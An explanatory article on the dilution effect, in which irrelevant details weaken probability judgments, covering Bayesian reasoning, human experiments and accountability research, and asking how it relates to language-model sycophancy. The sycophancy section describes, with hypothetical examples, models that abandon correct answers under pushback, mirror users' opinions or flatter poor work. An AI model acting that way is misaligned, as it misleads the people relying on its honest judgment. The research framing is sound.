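# The Dilution Effect in Language Models and Its Relation to Sycophancy

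## Irrelevant details, belief updating and sycophancy

The dilution effect is the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken a judgment based on relevant information. Psychologists found it in people, who tend to make more extreme predictions from one relevant fact than from the same fact mixed with irrelevant ones. It could also occur in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users often include unnecessary details when they describe a problem.

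Suppose a user asks a model how likely a student is to finish the year in the upper half of her class. The user gives one useful fact, that the student studies 31 hours a week, and the model answers 0.75. The user then adds that the student plays tennis three or four times a month and asks again, and the model answers 0.65. If strong and weak students are equally likely to play tennis that often, this detail is irrelevant and should not have lowered the estimate.

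This illustration uses invented numbers, but the student comes from an earlier study. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and told some of them that he also played tennis or racquetball. The study built on 1981 work by the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley. Tetlock and Boettger define the dilution effect by distinguishing diagnostic from nondiagnostic information, a distinction that probability theory makes exact.

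### Diagnostic and nondiagnostic information

Call the claim under judgment the hypothesis: here, that the student will finish in the upper half. A fact bears on the hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, or less probable. The likelihood ratio puts this into one number:

likelihood ratio = P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if the hypothesis is false)

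If 12% of students in the upper half study 31 hours a week and 4% of students in the lower half do, the likelihood ratio is 3. Any fact with a ratio other than 1 is diagnostic. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Nondiagnostic information is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so its ratio is 1. For example, if 30% of each half play tennis a few times a month, playing tennis that often is nondiagnostic. A hobby that only 1% of each half pursued would also be nondiagnostic, even though it would be more striking.

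Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Half of any class is in the upper half, so the odds that the student is in it are 1 before the user gives any details. The study hours have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 1 × 3 = 3, a probability of 0.75. The tennis has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds at 3 × 1 = 3 and the probability at 0.75. By this standard, the model's first answer was right and its second was wrong.

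Strongly diagnostic information can still leave a hypothesis improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American death figures for 2000 as an example. People who died that year were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as people who survived it, so being 75 or older is strong evidence that a person died. But because fewer than one in a hundred Americans died that year, learning that someone was 75 or older raises the probability that they died to only about 8%.

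Psychologists have liked to use games of chance partly because people seldom know a likelihood ratio exactly in other settings. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a task by the psychologist Shanteau with two boxes of beads. One box is 70% white and 30% red, and the other is 30% white and 70% red. The experimenter draws beads from one of them, putting each bead back before drawing the next. The probability of drawing two white beads is 0.49 from the mostly white box and 0.09 from the other. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5.4, so if the two boxes were equally likely at the start, the probability of the mostly white box rises to about 0.84. Suppose the next two beads are white and then red. Either box produces that pair with probability 0.21, so the estimate should stay at 0.84. Each of these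 two beads is diagnostic on its own, but they favor opposite boxes equally strongly, so together they carry no information about the box.

Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio for a detail like playing tennis, so Tetlock and Boettger relied on raters, and used a detail as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of them judged it to be of no value for the prediction. This is sensible but open to argument, because a likelihood ratio also depends on what one already knows. Among students who study 31 hours a week, those who still find time for tennis might be unusually well organised or unusually tired. If either were true, the tennis would be diagnostic once the study hours were known, and changing the estimate could be correct. Conversely, a report that the student studies 31 hours a week is diagnostic for someone who hasn't heard it before, but adds nothing for someone who is already certain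 of it.

### Measuring the shift

Probabilities are an awkward scale for comparing shifts. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75, but raises a probability of 0.9 only to about 0.96. Taking the logarithm of the odds, or log odds, turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The same fact then adds the same amount (about 1.1, using natural logarithms) whatever the starting probability, and a nondiagnostic fact adds zero. Separate pieces of evidence also add up, provided that they are independent of each other once one knows whether the hypothesis is true.

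Researchers who test models against Bayes' rule use the scale for this reason. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) took pairs of rival answers, such as two novelists who might be a speaker's favourite, and gave the model evidence, such as the speaker's taste for social observers. They compared the log likelihood ratio the model assigned to the evidence with the change in its log odds between the two answers. For a perfectly Bayesian model, the two numbers are equal.

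In the student's case the log odds fall from 1.10 to 0.62. A drop of that size would be correct if playing tennis had a likelihood ratio of about 0.62, meaning that it was about 1.6 times as common in the lower half of the class as in the upper half. The model may be treating tennis as evidence of a lower finish, or the mention of tennis may be weakening the effect of the useful fact, which is called dilution. A second student can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose she studies only 3 hours a week, with a likelihood ratio of one third, so that her probability of finishing in the upper half is 0.25. If the model treats tennis as evidence of a lower finish, mentioning it should lower her estimate too, to about 0.17. That would be a directional pull, a shift towards one particular answer caused by an irrelevant detail. If her estimate rises instead, to 0.35 for example, no fixed likelihood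 ratio for tennis can explain both results. Dilution can explain them, because both estimates have moved back towards the initial 0.5.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use a model's "belief" to mean the probability that a researcher obtains from it, and they make no assumption about what goes on inside the model. The method of obtaining this number, called elicitation, varies between studies. Atwell and colleagues ask the model to state a percentage, while Imran and colleagues read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each possible answer. When either study reports that an estimate moved, it means that the number obtained by its method changed.

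### What sycophancy usually means

Users can also change a model's answer without supplying any facts, which is usually called sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to Cotra, who wrote in 2021 of people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", and to Perez and colleagues, who noted in 2022 that models tend to repeat back a user's preferred answers. The popular definition comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which applies the word to responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth.

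In most discussions, sycophancy covers agreeing with a user's stated opinion, giving in to pushback, and flattering the user. All three could occur in the conversation about the student. The user might say, "I think she'll end up near the bottom", and the model might lower its estimate to match. The user might reply to a sound estimate with only "Are you sure?", and the model might abandon it. Or the user might be the student's tutor and show the model a poor study plan, which the model then praises.

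*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a separate published benchmark for each behaviour. The pushback benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. The opinion benchmark measures how often the model's answer mirrors the view the user has expressed. The third benchmark concerns the user's "face", the image that people want to have of themselves. A second model grades each response on whether it validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, and accepts the user's premise without challenge.

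*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "sycophancy" for agreement where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance, so a model that confirms a correct claim is not being sycophantic. A kind tone doesn't prove sycophancy either. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model can tell the user that it sees the poem's appeal and still call the poem flawed. The paper uses the term "substantive sycophancy" for cases where the user's liking changes the model's verdict.

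A working definition of sycophancy that covers these cases is a model's tendency to tailor its answers to the user when doing so makes them less accurate or overrides its own independent judgment. The exact boundary is disputed, but the central cases are clear enough to compare with the tennis example.

### Why an irrelevant detail is different

The remark about tennis contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The user has not predicted how the student will do or objected to the first estimate, and has no pride at stake in the answer. This affects how the effect can be measured as well as whether to call it sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, ask models factual questions in three versions: alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. They can then count how often an answer moves towards the opinion.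 With the tennis remark, there is no opinion to measure against. When the estimate moves from 0.75 towards 0.5, it approaches a figure that the user never mentioned and has no evident reason to want.

A model's mistake is easier to detect when the added information is an irrelevant detail than when it is the user's opinion, though it is harder to classify as sycophancy. A truly nondiagnostic detail should not shift the estimate at all. A user's opinion, as Atwell and colleagues stress, can itself be evidence. If the user has taught the student for three years and expects her to do badly, that expectation is more probable if she is going to do badly, so its likelihood ratio is not 1 and a sensible estimate should move somewhat. It is hard to say how far it should move and how much of the actual movement is deference. To separate deference from a response to the evidence, Atwell and colleagues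 also present the same opinion as coming from an unnamed third party and look for an extra shift when the user holds it.

### Three questions

The tennis case raises three questions: whether models react to such details the way people do, whether the reaction is an error, and whether it is sycophancy.

Models learn from text that people wrote, which gives some reason to expect them to react as people do, but only experiments can show whether they do. The tennis detail might equally have no effect on a model's estimate, or it might shift the estimate in one fixed direction because the model associates tennis with success. A useful experiment has to distinguish between these outcomes, and a single drop from 0.75 to 0.65 is not enough to do that.

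For beads drawn from a box, arithmetic settles whether the reaction is an error. The question is harder in conversation, because people usually mention things for a reason. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, an article on human judgment, argues that the effect arises partly because the rules of everyday communication usually lead listeners to treat whatever a speaker presents as relevant. A listener who assumes that the user mentioned tennis for a reason may be reasoning sensibly from a false premise.

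That same presumption makes sycophancy harder to identify. A model that gives weight to the tennis because the user seemed to think it mattered is, in a weak sense, fitting its answer to the user. But if the model would have made the same shift after reading about the tennis in a school record, it is weighing evidence badly. The two faults could produce identical numbers in the student's case, yet they would need different fixes, because training a model to disagree with its users would not help one that cannot disregard an irrelevant detail in a file.

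## The dilution effect in people

Psychologists first studied dilution with containers of colored objects and then with descriptions of people. With both kinds of task, the effect has appeared in some studies but not in others.

### From containers to people

In *Inferences based on nondiagnostic information*, Troutman and Shanteau (1977) told participants what each of two containers held and had them judge which one a series of samples came from, much as in the task with red and white beads. The experimenters chose the sequence of samples beforehand and asked for a revised probability as the samples arrived. According to *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), samples that were equally probable from either container moved people's estimates towards 0.5.

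Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named the effect in 1981 and extended it to judgments about people. Fein and Hilton (1992) describe one of the experiments in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*. Participants predicted how strong an electric shock a student could withstand. Those who knew only the student's subject expected an engineering student to withstand stronger shocks than a music student. Those who also learned something useless, such as that the student was Catholic, predicted a smaller difference. The useless detail weakened a stereotype about engineers, so the diluted prediction was not necessarily worse.

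The grade-prediction task that Tetlock and Boettger later used also comes from the 1981 experiments and from those that Zukier published in 1982. In the original, useless details such as how many plants the student kept made people's predictions more moderate, sometimes dramatically. Details that are useless separately might suggest something in combination, so Zukier checked that raters still found them useless when they saw them together. Later researchers copied this precaution.

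Tetlock and Boettger's version of the task gives an idea of how large the effect can be. The figures here come from the half of their participants who did not expect to have to justify their predictions. The experimenters told everyone that the average grade at the university was about 3.0, and that anyone who found the information useless should predict this average. From the study hours alone, participants predicted grades that were on average 0.575 points away from it. When the description also mentioned details such as tennis, cheerfulness and a reputation for honesty, the distance fell to 0.315, a drop of almost half. In a second task, participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11. Irrelevant details, including an IQ of 110 and a skiing injury, cut the average distance from the midpoint of 6 from 2.35 to 1.45. Each of these averages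 comes from only 20 people.

A cheerful student who plays some tennis may sound like an average student, so a prediction closer to the average would make sense. To check this, Tetlock and Boettger asked another 40 raters whether each detail was useless or a sign of an average grade, and more than 80% called it useless. This makes that explanation less likely, although the raters judged the details without seeing the study hours.

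### Why a useless detail might weaken a judgment

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley attributed dilution to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that Kahneman and Tversky had described in 1973. People using it judge how likely an outcome is by how closely the case resembles it. In Tversky's later theory of similarity, two things are more alike the more features they share, and less alike the more features only one of them has.

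People who hear that a student studies 3 hours a week predict poor grades because the student closely resembles most people's picture of a failing student, who studies very little. If they then learn that the student plays tennis and keeps plants, the resemblance weakens because neither detail is part of that picture, and their prediction moves towards the middle. The same details also make a prediction of good grades less extreme for a student who studies 31 hours a week, because they aren't part of the picture of an outstanding student either.

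Another explanation is that people may average the log odds from separate pieces of evidence, whereas Bayes' rule adds them. Averaging is central to the psychologist Norman Anderson's integration theory, which Troutman and Shanteau cite. For the student who studies 31 hours a week, the tennis detail contributes log odds of 0, so adding it to the 1.10 from the study hours leaves the sum at 1.10 and the probability at 0.75. Averaging the two gives (1.10 + 0)/2 = 0.55, a probability of 0.63. A second useless detail leaves the sum at 1.10 but lowers the average to 1.10/3 = 0.37, a probability of 0.59.

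| What the judge knows | Probability if evidence adds | Probability if evidence averages |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only (likelihood ratio 3) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Study hours and tennis (ratio 1) | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Study hours, tennis and plants (ratio 1 each) | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Study hours and an equally strong fact (ratio 3) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Study hours and a weaker supporting fact (ratio 1.5) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

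The bottom two rows test averaging without using any useless information. Someone who averages becomes no more confident on hearing a second fact as strong as the first, and less confident on hearing a weaker fact that points the same way. Tetlock and Boettger gave some participants extra reasons to expect the same grades, for instance that the hard-working student found the courses extremely interesting. Among participants who did not expect to justify themselves, the predictions' distance from the average grew only from 0.575 to 0.67 points, a change that was not statistically significant. This result fits averaging better than adding. But students who study 31 hours a week probably enjoy their courses, and facts that overlap like this should not add up in full.

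The table simplifies Anderson's theory, which allowed for a starting opinion and for some items to weigh more than others, so a useless detail need not halve the log odds. Averaging also implies that dilution should be worst when there is little relevant evidence. With equal weights, one useless detail reduces the effect of a single useful fact by half, but reduces the effect of nine equally strong facts by only a tenth.

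Fein and Hilton report that some useless details dilute more than others. In three earlier studies from 1989, Hilton and Fein had separated details that often help in judging people, though not in the judgment at hand, from details that hardly ever help. For example, someone's relationship with their parents reveals little about how health-conscious they are but would be useful for many other judgments, so Hilton and Fein called such details "pseudorelevant". The fact that someone bought a notebook before their first class is useless for almost any judgment. Pseudorelevant details consistently weakened the effect of stereotypes, while clearly irrelevant ones barely weakened it.

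According to Fein and Hilton, the dilution effect occurs because people apply their beliefs about a group only to members who seem typical of it. In their example, someone who trusts doctors meets one who is unusually tall and completely bald. Height and baldness don't indicate competence, but this doctor doesn't match the usual image, so the person's general trust in doctors carries over less. In their 1992 experiment, Democrats and Republicans said whether they would vote for a candidate from one of the two parties. Pseudorelevant details made the candidate seem less representative of the party than clearly irrelevant details did, and voters' intentions followed their attitude to the party less closely. The two changes were correlated.

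If fit with the category is what matters, a useless detail that fits well should strengthen a prediction. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, confirmed this in two experiments. Predictions weakened, strengthened or stayed the same depending on how typical the details were. Peters and Rothbart concluded that Nisbett and his colleagues had found dilution because the details they used made the student a worse match for the category.

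This complicates the earlier two-student test for telling dilution apart from directional pull. Suppose the shock experiment also mentioned that the student wears a calculator watch, which fits the stereotype of an engineer. This should raise the shock tolerance people predict for an engineering student. The watch doesn't fit the stereotype of a music student, so it should weaken the prediction that a music student has low tolerance. Both estimates would then rise, as they would if people took the watch as evidence of toughness. An experimenter could avoid the confusion by using several details that differ in how well they fit each category.

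The dilution effect may arise mainly because people overestimate useful evidence when they see it alone. The similarity, averaging and fit explanations instead place the error in how people combine useful and useless evidence. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on a task with objectively correct answers. Participants showed the usual gap between judgments with and without the useless evidence, but they were fairly accurate when they had both pieces. They made their larger error when they saw only the useful piece and overestimated its strength. In the student example, it is as if people said 0.85 after hearing the study hours and 0.75 after also hearing about the tennis. The drop looks like dilution, but the correct answer is 0.75 in both cases.

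Sanborn and colleagues think that people shown a single piece of evidence make biased assumptions about the evidence they lack. *How decisions are prone to biases in a fast paced crisis*, a Warwick Business School article by one of the researchers, illustrates the dilution effect with a murder suspect. People who hear incriminating evidence are less confident of the suspect's guilt if they also hear that the suspect is of average height and has normal vision. On this account, people who hear only the incriminating evidence may be assuming that the missing facts would incriminate the suspect too, and a neutral fact leaves less room for that assumption. In an earlier paper on the same idea, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants judged likelihood ratios for simple perceptual stimuli, so the researchers could check whether each judgment was accurate and not just which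 of two judgments was stronger. The grade experiments don't allow this check, since nobody knows what grade a student who studies 31 hours should get.

### A theft with known probabilities

Albertazzi and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 379 participants at the University of Siena. It combined the known probabilities of the container tasks with the kind of story in which people usually encounter irrelevant details. Each participant judged which of two possibilities was true by reporting a probability between 0 and 1 on a slider, at the start and after each of ten signals.

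A computer drew the signals at random. In every round, a signal had a 0.45 chance of favoring the true possibility, a 0.30 chance of favoring the false one, and a 0.25 chance of being nondiagnostic. Participants knew these figures. An informative signal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, enough to move someone's belief from 0.5 to 0.6. The nondiagnostic signal has a ratio of 0.25/0.25 = 1 and should not change anyone's belief.

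The participants saw one of three versions. In the story version, a small town has suffered a series of thefts, and one of two suspects is guilty. Informative clues named a suspect, for example as someone seen loitering near the victims' houses. Nondiagnostic clues gave details of the investigation without naming either suspect. The second version kept the story and the informative clues but replaced each nondiagnostic clue with a message that there was no new information. In the urn version, participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns instead of a story. The urns held different proportions of two colors but equal proportions of white balls, so drawing a white ball gave no information about which urn it came from.

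| | Story | Story with no-information messages | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 112 | 139 |
| Average size of revision after a useless signal | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| How often people revised after a useless signal | 76.3% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Participants who best fit a rule of leaving the estimate unchanged | 46.9% | 83.0% | 65.5% |
| Participants who best fit a rule of resetting it to 0.5 | 36.7% | 8.9% | 21.6% |

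People changed their answers surprisingly often even when the message contained nothing, which suggests that some of the change comes merely from being asked again. Those changes were small, and the useless clues in the story produced changes almost three times as large. The averages in the table count movement in either direction, so they do not establish dilution by themselves, and the evidence for it comes from where the estimates moved.

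Many participants in the story version moved to exactly 0.5 after a useless clue, sometimes from estimates that had strongly favored one suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues call this a belief reset. Resets also happened in the urn version, but almost never after a no-information message. When the evidence so far favored one suspect by one to four clues, resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more common after useless clues than after no-information messages. The difference between the story and the urn is less certain. Resets were somewhat more common in the story at every level of accumulated evidence, but no single difference was statistically significant. However, a significantly larger share of participants fit the resetting rule in the story than in the urn.

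The researchers classified participants by comparing each person's reports with four rules. Two of them follow Bayes' rule after informative signals but allow a person to react too strongly or too weakly. These two differ only in what happens after a useless signal, and the table gives their shares. The other two rules describe people who jump to complete certainty after every informative signal. About a tenth of participants in both the story and the urn versions did this and also went to 0.5 after useless signals. Most of the resetting in the story came from people who otherwise updated more gradually.

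People who return to 0.5 might do so only briefly and then go back to their earlier estimate. Their response to the next informative signal tests this. Suppose a participant puts the probability that a suspect is guilty at 0.8, resets to 0.5, and then receives a clue incriminating that suspect. The participant should now report about 0.86 if they kept the old estimate in mind, but 0.6 if they are starting again from 0.5. Actual reports were close to the second prediction. They differed from it by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the story and 1.7 with the urn, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. They differed from the prediction based on the old estimate by 18.9 and 15.6 points. The resets therefore seem to last, though the researchers do not go so far as to conclude that participants had truly adopted 0.5 as their belief.

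None of the older explanations fits these resets well. The useless clues did not describe the suspects, so they could hardly make either one seem less like a typical thief. Averaging 0.8 with a neutral signal should give a number between 0.5 and 0.8, not 0.5 itself. Random slider errors would not cluster at one number, and the slider had no starting position that could have suggested 0.5. Participants also overreacted to informative signals, consistent with Sanborn and colleagues' results, but correcting for overconfidence would not usually bring an estimate to exactly 0.5.

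Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that useless clues may make people unsure how to read the evidence they already have. The payment scheme then gives them a reason to report 0.5, which earned 75 points whichever suspect was guilty. For example, a participant might think the probability could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Reporting 0.6 would earn an average of 80 points if the true figure is 0.8 but 72 if it is 0.4, so a cautious person might prefer the certain 75. This remains a conjecture because the experiment did not measure uncertainty or caution. If it is right, some of the resetting depends on how the researchers elicited the estimates, and a different payment scheme could produce less of it.

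Studies that report only group averages can also hide these resets. If four people in ten discard all their evidence and go from 0.8 to 0.5, while the other six correctly stay at 0.8, the average falls to 0.68, which could be mistaken for a little dilution in everyone. Fein and Hilton noted a related problem with their voters. Some may read a useless detail as flattering to the candidate and others as damaging, and among people selected for their strong views, these differences can move the average towards the middle.

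Throwing away evidence delays decisions that require a certain amount of it. Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who follow Bayes' rule except that they reset as often as the participants did, and counted how many signals they needed to reach a probability of 0.95 for one suspect or the other. The median was 40 with no resets, 42 with the reset rate from the no-information version, and 74 with the rate from the story. For a threshold of 0.80, the medians were 14, 14 and 17. Real participants also departed from Bayes' rule in other ways, so these figures illustrate the delay rather than predict it.

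### Where the effect is weak or absent

*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports dilution in judgments of products as well as people. Dilution has also appeared in tasks where the right answer is known. But useless information does not reliably cause it, and two attempts to reproduce early findings have failed.

LaBella and Koehler (2004) returned to the container task and, like Troutman and Shanteau, stated what the containers held and chose the samples themselves. Albertazzi and colleagues recount that people who revised their estimates step by step largely ignored the neutral evidence, as they should. The conflict between the two experiments is less stark given the Siena results, in which about two thirds of participants in the urn version fit a rule of ignoring white balls and only a minority reset. Whether a group's average shows dilution could depend on how many of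 its members reset, but nobody has sorted the participants in the two older experiments this way.

The other failed replication, *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022), tested the grade task itself in a preregistered experiment with 796 people. As in the original, participants received information that pointed to a high or a low grade average, either alone or with irrelevant details. The researchers used a range of irrelevant details so that the result would not depend on one unlucky choice, and they found no evidence of dilution.

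This result deserves more weight than the earlier successes with the same task because the sample was large and the plan was fixed in advance. Peters and Rothbart's work suggests one way to reconcile them. A varied set of details may include some that fit the picture of a strong or weak student and some that don't, and their effects could cancel out. But the materials overlapped, since Tetlock and Boettger had also used one of the 2022 details, that the student describes himself as cheerful. Dilution is now in doubt, at least for predicting grades.

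Evidence from simulated juries is mixed too. In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) gave 200 people recruited online a shortened account of a real Paris case in which a man was accused of an assault that led to another man's death. Participants rated the probability of guilt before and after reading further evidence. Everyone read that the defendant had repeatedly threatened the victim, and half also read that he walked with long strides and liked bright clothes. Some participants read that these statements came from named witnesses, a reliable one for the threats and an unreliable one for the clothes, while others read them with no particular source.

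After excluding 15 people who had finished too quickly, Madsen and colleagues found that the threats raised the rating less when they came with the useless details. Without witnesses, the average rating rose by about 9 points out of 100 for those who read only about the threats, and by about 5 for those who read everything. The two groups' final ratings were almost the same, 69.9 and 69.2, because the group with the useless details had started higher. Part of the apparent dilution may therefore be due to a chance difference in starting ratings. With witnesses, the rating rose by about 7 points after the threats alone and fell by about 1 when the unreliable witness added the useless details.

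A follow-up with 100 people asked how convinced of guilt a juror would be, with and without the useless statement. When a reliable witness reported the threats, the rating was 71.6 on that testimony alone and 63.8 after an unreliable witness described the clothes. When the witnesses swapped statements, the useless one made no significant difference. Madsen and colleagues infer that dilution depends on the reliability of the witness who gives the useless information. But in the swapped version, the unreliable witness's report of the threats lowered the estimate of guilt from 64.2 to 56.1, so there was no incriminating effect to dilute. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to keep the same witness for the threats and change only the one who describes the clothes.

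## Accountability and other attempts to reduce dilution in people

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify one's judgment to others. It reduces several biases, but it made dilution worse in the main experiment on the effect. Tetlock and Boettger found that useless details weakened predictions about twice as much among people who expected to justify themselves as among people who answered anonymously.

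Good evidence supports the assumption, much of it from Tetlock's earlier work. In a 1983 study of a legal case, accountability eliminated the primacy effect, in which first impressions outweigh later evidence. In 1985 Tetlock found that accountability reduced overattribution, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character or opinions and overlook the pressures of their situation. In 1987 Tetlock and Kim asked participants to predict how others had answered a personality test. Accountability made the predictions more accurate and participants' confidence in them more realistic.

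People who show these biases neglect something relevant, such as late evidence or the pressures on the person they are judging. Accountability makes people consider more information, so they neglect less. But people who dilute their predictions already consider too much, so Tetlock and Boettger predicted that accountability would make dilution worse.

### The 1989 experiment

The 160 undergraduates in the experiment did both tasks described earlier, predicting a student's grade average and judging how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Each task had 16 versions, with ten participants in each. The versions differed in whether participants were accountable, whether the useful facts pointed to a high or a low answer, and what else the description contained. Some participants read only the useful facts, such as the weekly study hours. Others also read useless details,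 further evidence pointing the same way, or evidence pointing the opposite way.

Forty-five other students had rated about 50 candidate facts for each task, and Tetlock and Boettger used the 80% rule described earlier to choose the useless details from these facts.

The experimenters told the anonymous participants that nobody could trace their answers to them. They told the accountable participants that researchers would later interview them about the types of information people use to form impressions of others, and had them sign a form allowing the researchers to tape the interview. Participants learned this before they saw any evidence. They then read a description, spent five minutes writing down their thoughts about it, and made their prediction.

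The table gives the average distance of the predictions from the average grade of 3.0, or from the midpoint of 6 on the child-abuse scale.

| What participants read | Grades, anonymous | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, anonymous | Child abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Useful facts and useless details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
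| Useful facts and opposing evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Useful facts and more supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Distance lost to useless details | 45% | 82% | 38% | 82% |

Accountable participants who knew only that a student worked 31 hours a week predicted a grade average of roughly 3.6. Those who also read about things like tennis and cheerfulness predicted roughly 3.1, barely above the university average. Accountability increased dilution in both tasks, and the increases were statistically significant.

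The design includes the two-student comparison that helps distinguish dilution from directional pull. Predictions for the hard-working student and the idle one were nearly symmetrical, and both moved towards the average.

The experiment was small, and the same students did both tasks, so the child-abuse result is not from a separate sample. The failed 2022 replication of the grade task also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Even so, the 1989 results do not support accountability as a way to reduce dilution.

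### Caution or harder thinking

Accountable participants were willing to make extreme predictions when they thought the evidence justified them. With only the useful facts, their predictions were slightly more extreme than those of anonymous participants. With more supporting evidence, their predictions were more extreme still, and in the child-abuse task their average distance from the midpoint was a full point greater than that of the anonymous participants. This suggests that people who expect an interview don't simply avoid extreme answers because they are harder to defend, which would have made their predictions more moderate whatever they had read.

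Accountability did not make people better at recognizing which evidence mattered, though. Accountable participants who read useless details predicted grades only 0.11 points from the average, close to the 0.075 points for those who read opposing evidence. Details about tennis and cheerfulness affected predictions almost as much as learning that a student who studied 31 hours a week found most courses boring and disliked intellectual activities.

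Participants' written thoughts suggest what went wrong. Two coders rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures how many interpretations a person considers and how much they connect those interpretations. In the grade task, accountable and anonymous participants scored about the same when given only useful facts (1.35 and 1.40, respectively). When useless details were included, accountable participants scored 2.10 and anonymous ones 1.50.

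The accountable participants tried hard to find a use for the details. One thought the student's never having dated anyone for more than two months was a sign of emotional instability, which would harm his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. A third inferred from his occasional tennis that he had plenty of energy and would do well. The details may therefore have shifted individual predictions in different directions, even though the group averages show dilution. Tetlock and Boettger expected the effect to disappear for facts too remote for anyone to connect to the student, such as methane storms on Jupiter.

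They explain their results by arguing that accountability makes people think in more complex ways, and that complex thinking about useless details makes their predictions less extreme. Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Among participants who read useless details, the more complex thinkers made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks. Among those who read extra supporting evidence, the more complex thinkers tended to make more extreme predictions.

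Complexity of thought may explain only part of accountability's effect. Among participants who read useless details, the correlation between accountability and extreme predictions was −0.36 for grades and −0.35 for child abuse. Adjusting for complexity reduced these correlations to −0.21 and −0.23. Neither was still statistically significant, but each comparison included only 40 people, so this is weak evidence that accountability had no remaining effect. In a further analysis that adjusted for complexity, accountability still increased dilution significantly in the grade task, and the increase narrowly missed significance in the child abuse task.

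Complexity also had little connection with dilution among anonymous participants, so it does not explain dilution in general. Tetlock and Boettger measured complexity without controlling it, so something else, such as the promised interview, could have produced both the elaborate thoughts and the moderate predictions. A person preparing to discuss "the types of information that people use" has a reason to use as much information as possible. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that participants could reasonably have assumed the researchers had included every detail for a purpose.

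### When accountability helps

Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it, or strengthens it. Much depends on when people learn they are accountable, whether they know their audience's views, and whether they must answer for their reasoning or for the result.

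Accountability is most useful when people learn of it before they see the evidence. According to Tetlock's 1985 review, people in his murder-trial study processed the evidence with fewer preconceptions only if they knew beforehand that they were accountable. People who have already taken a position tend to put their effort into defending it.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the effects of commitment and audience. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and others afterwards. The accountable participants expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. The experimenters told some of them that this person was consistently liberal, told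 others that the person was consistently conservative, and told the rest nothing about the person's views.

The results supported the predictions. People who knew their audience's views and had not committed themselves shifted their opinions towards those views. People who did not know the audience's views thought about the issues in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already committed themselves mainly thought of reasons why they were right.

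People tend to conform when they know their audience's views, because agreeing is an easy way to avoid disapproval and does not require weighing the arguments. If they do not know those views, they have to prepare for criticism from any side. Conforming to a known view resembles a model's agreement with a user's stated opinion. It differs from dilution because the judgment moves towards whatever the audience believes, which could be an extreme position.

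Professionals conform too, at least in some tasks. In *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, Duh, Chang and Chen (2006) found that auditors shifted towards the preference of the person they answered to when the task had little structure, but not when it had more. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led people to emphasize information that was acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information.

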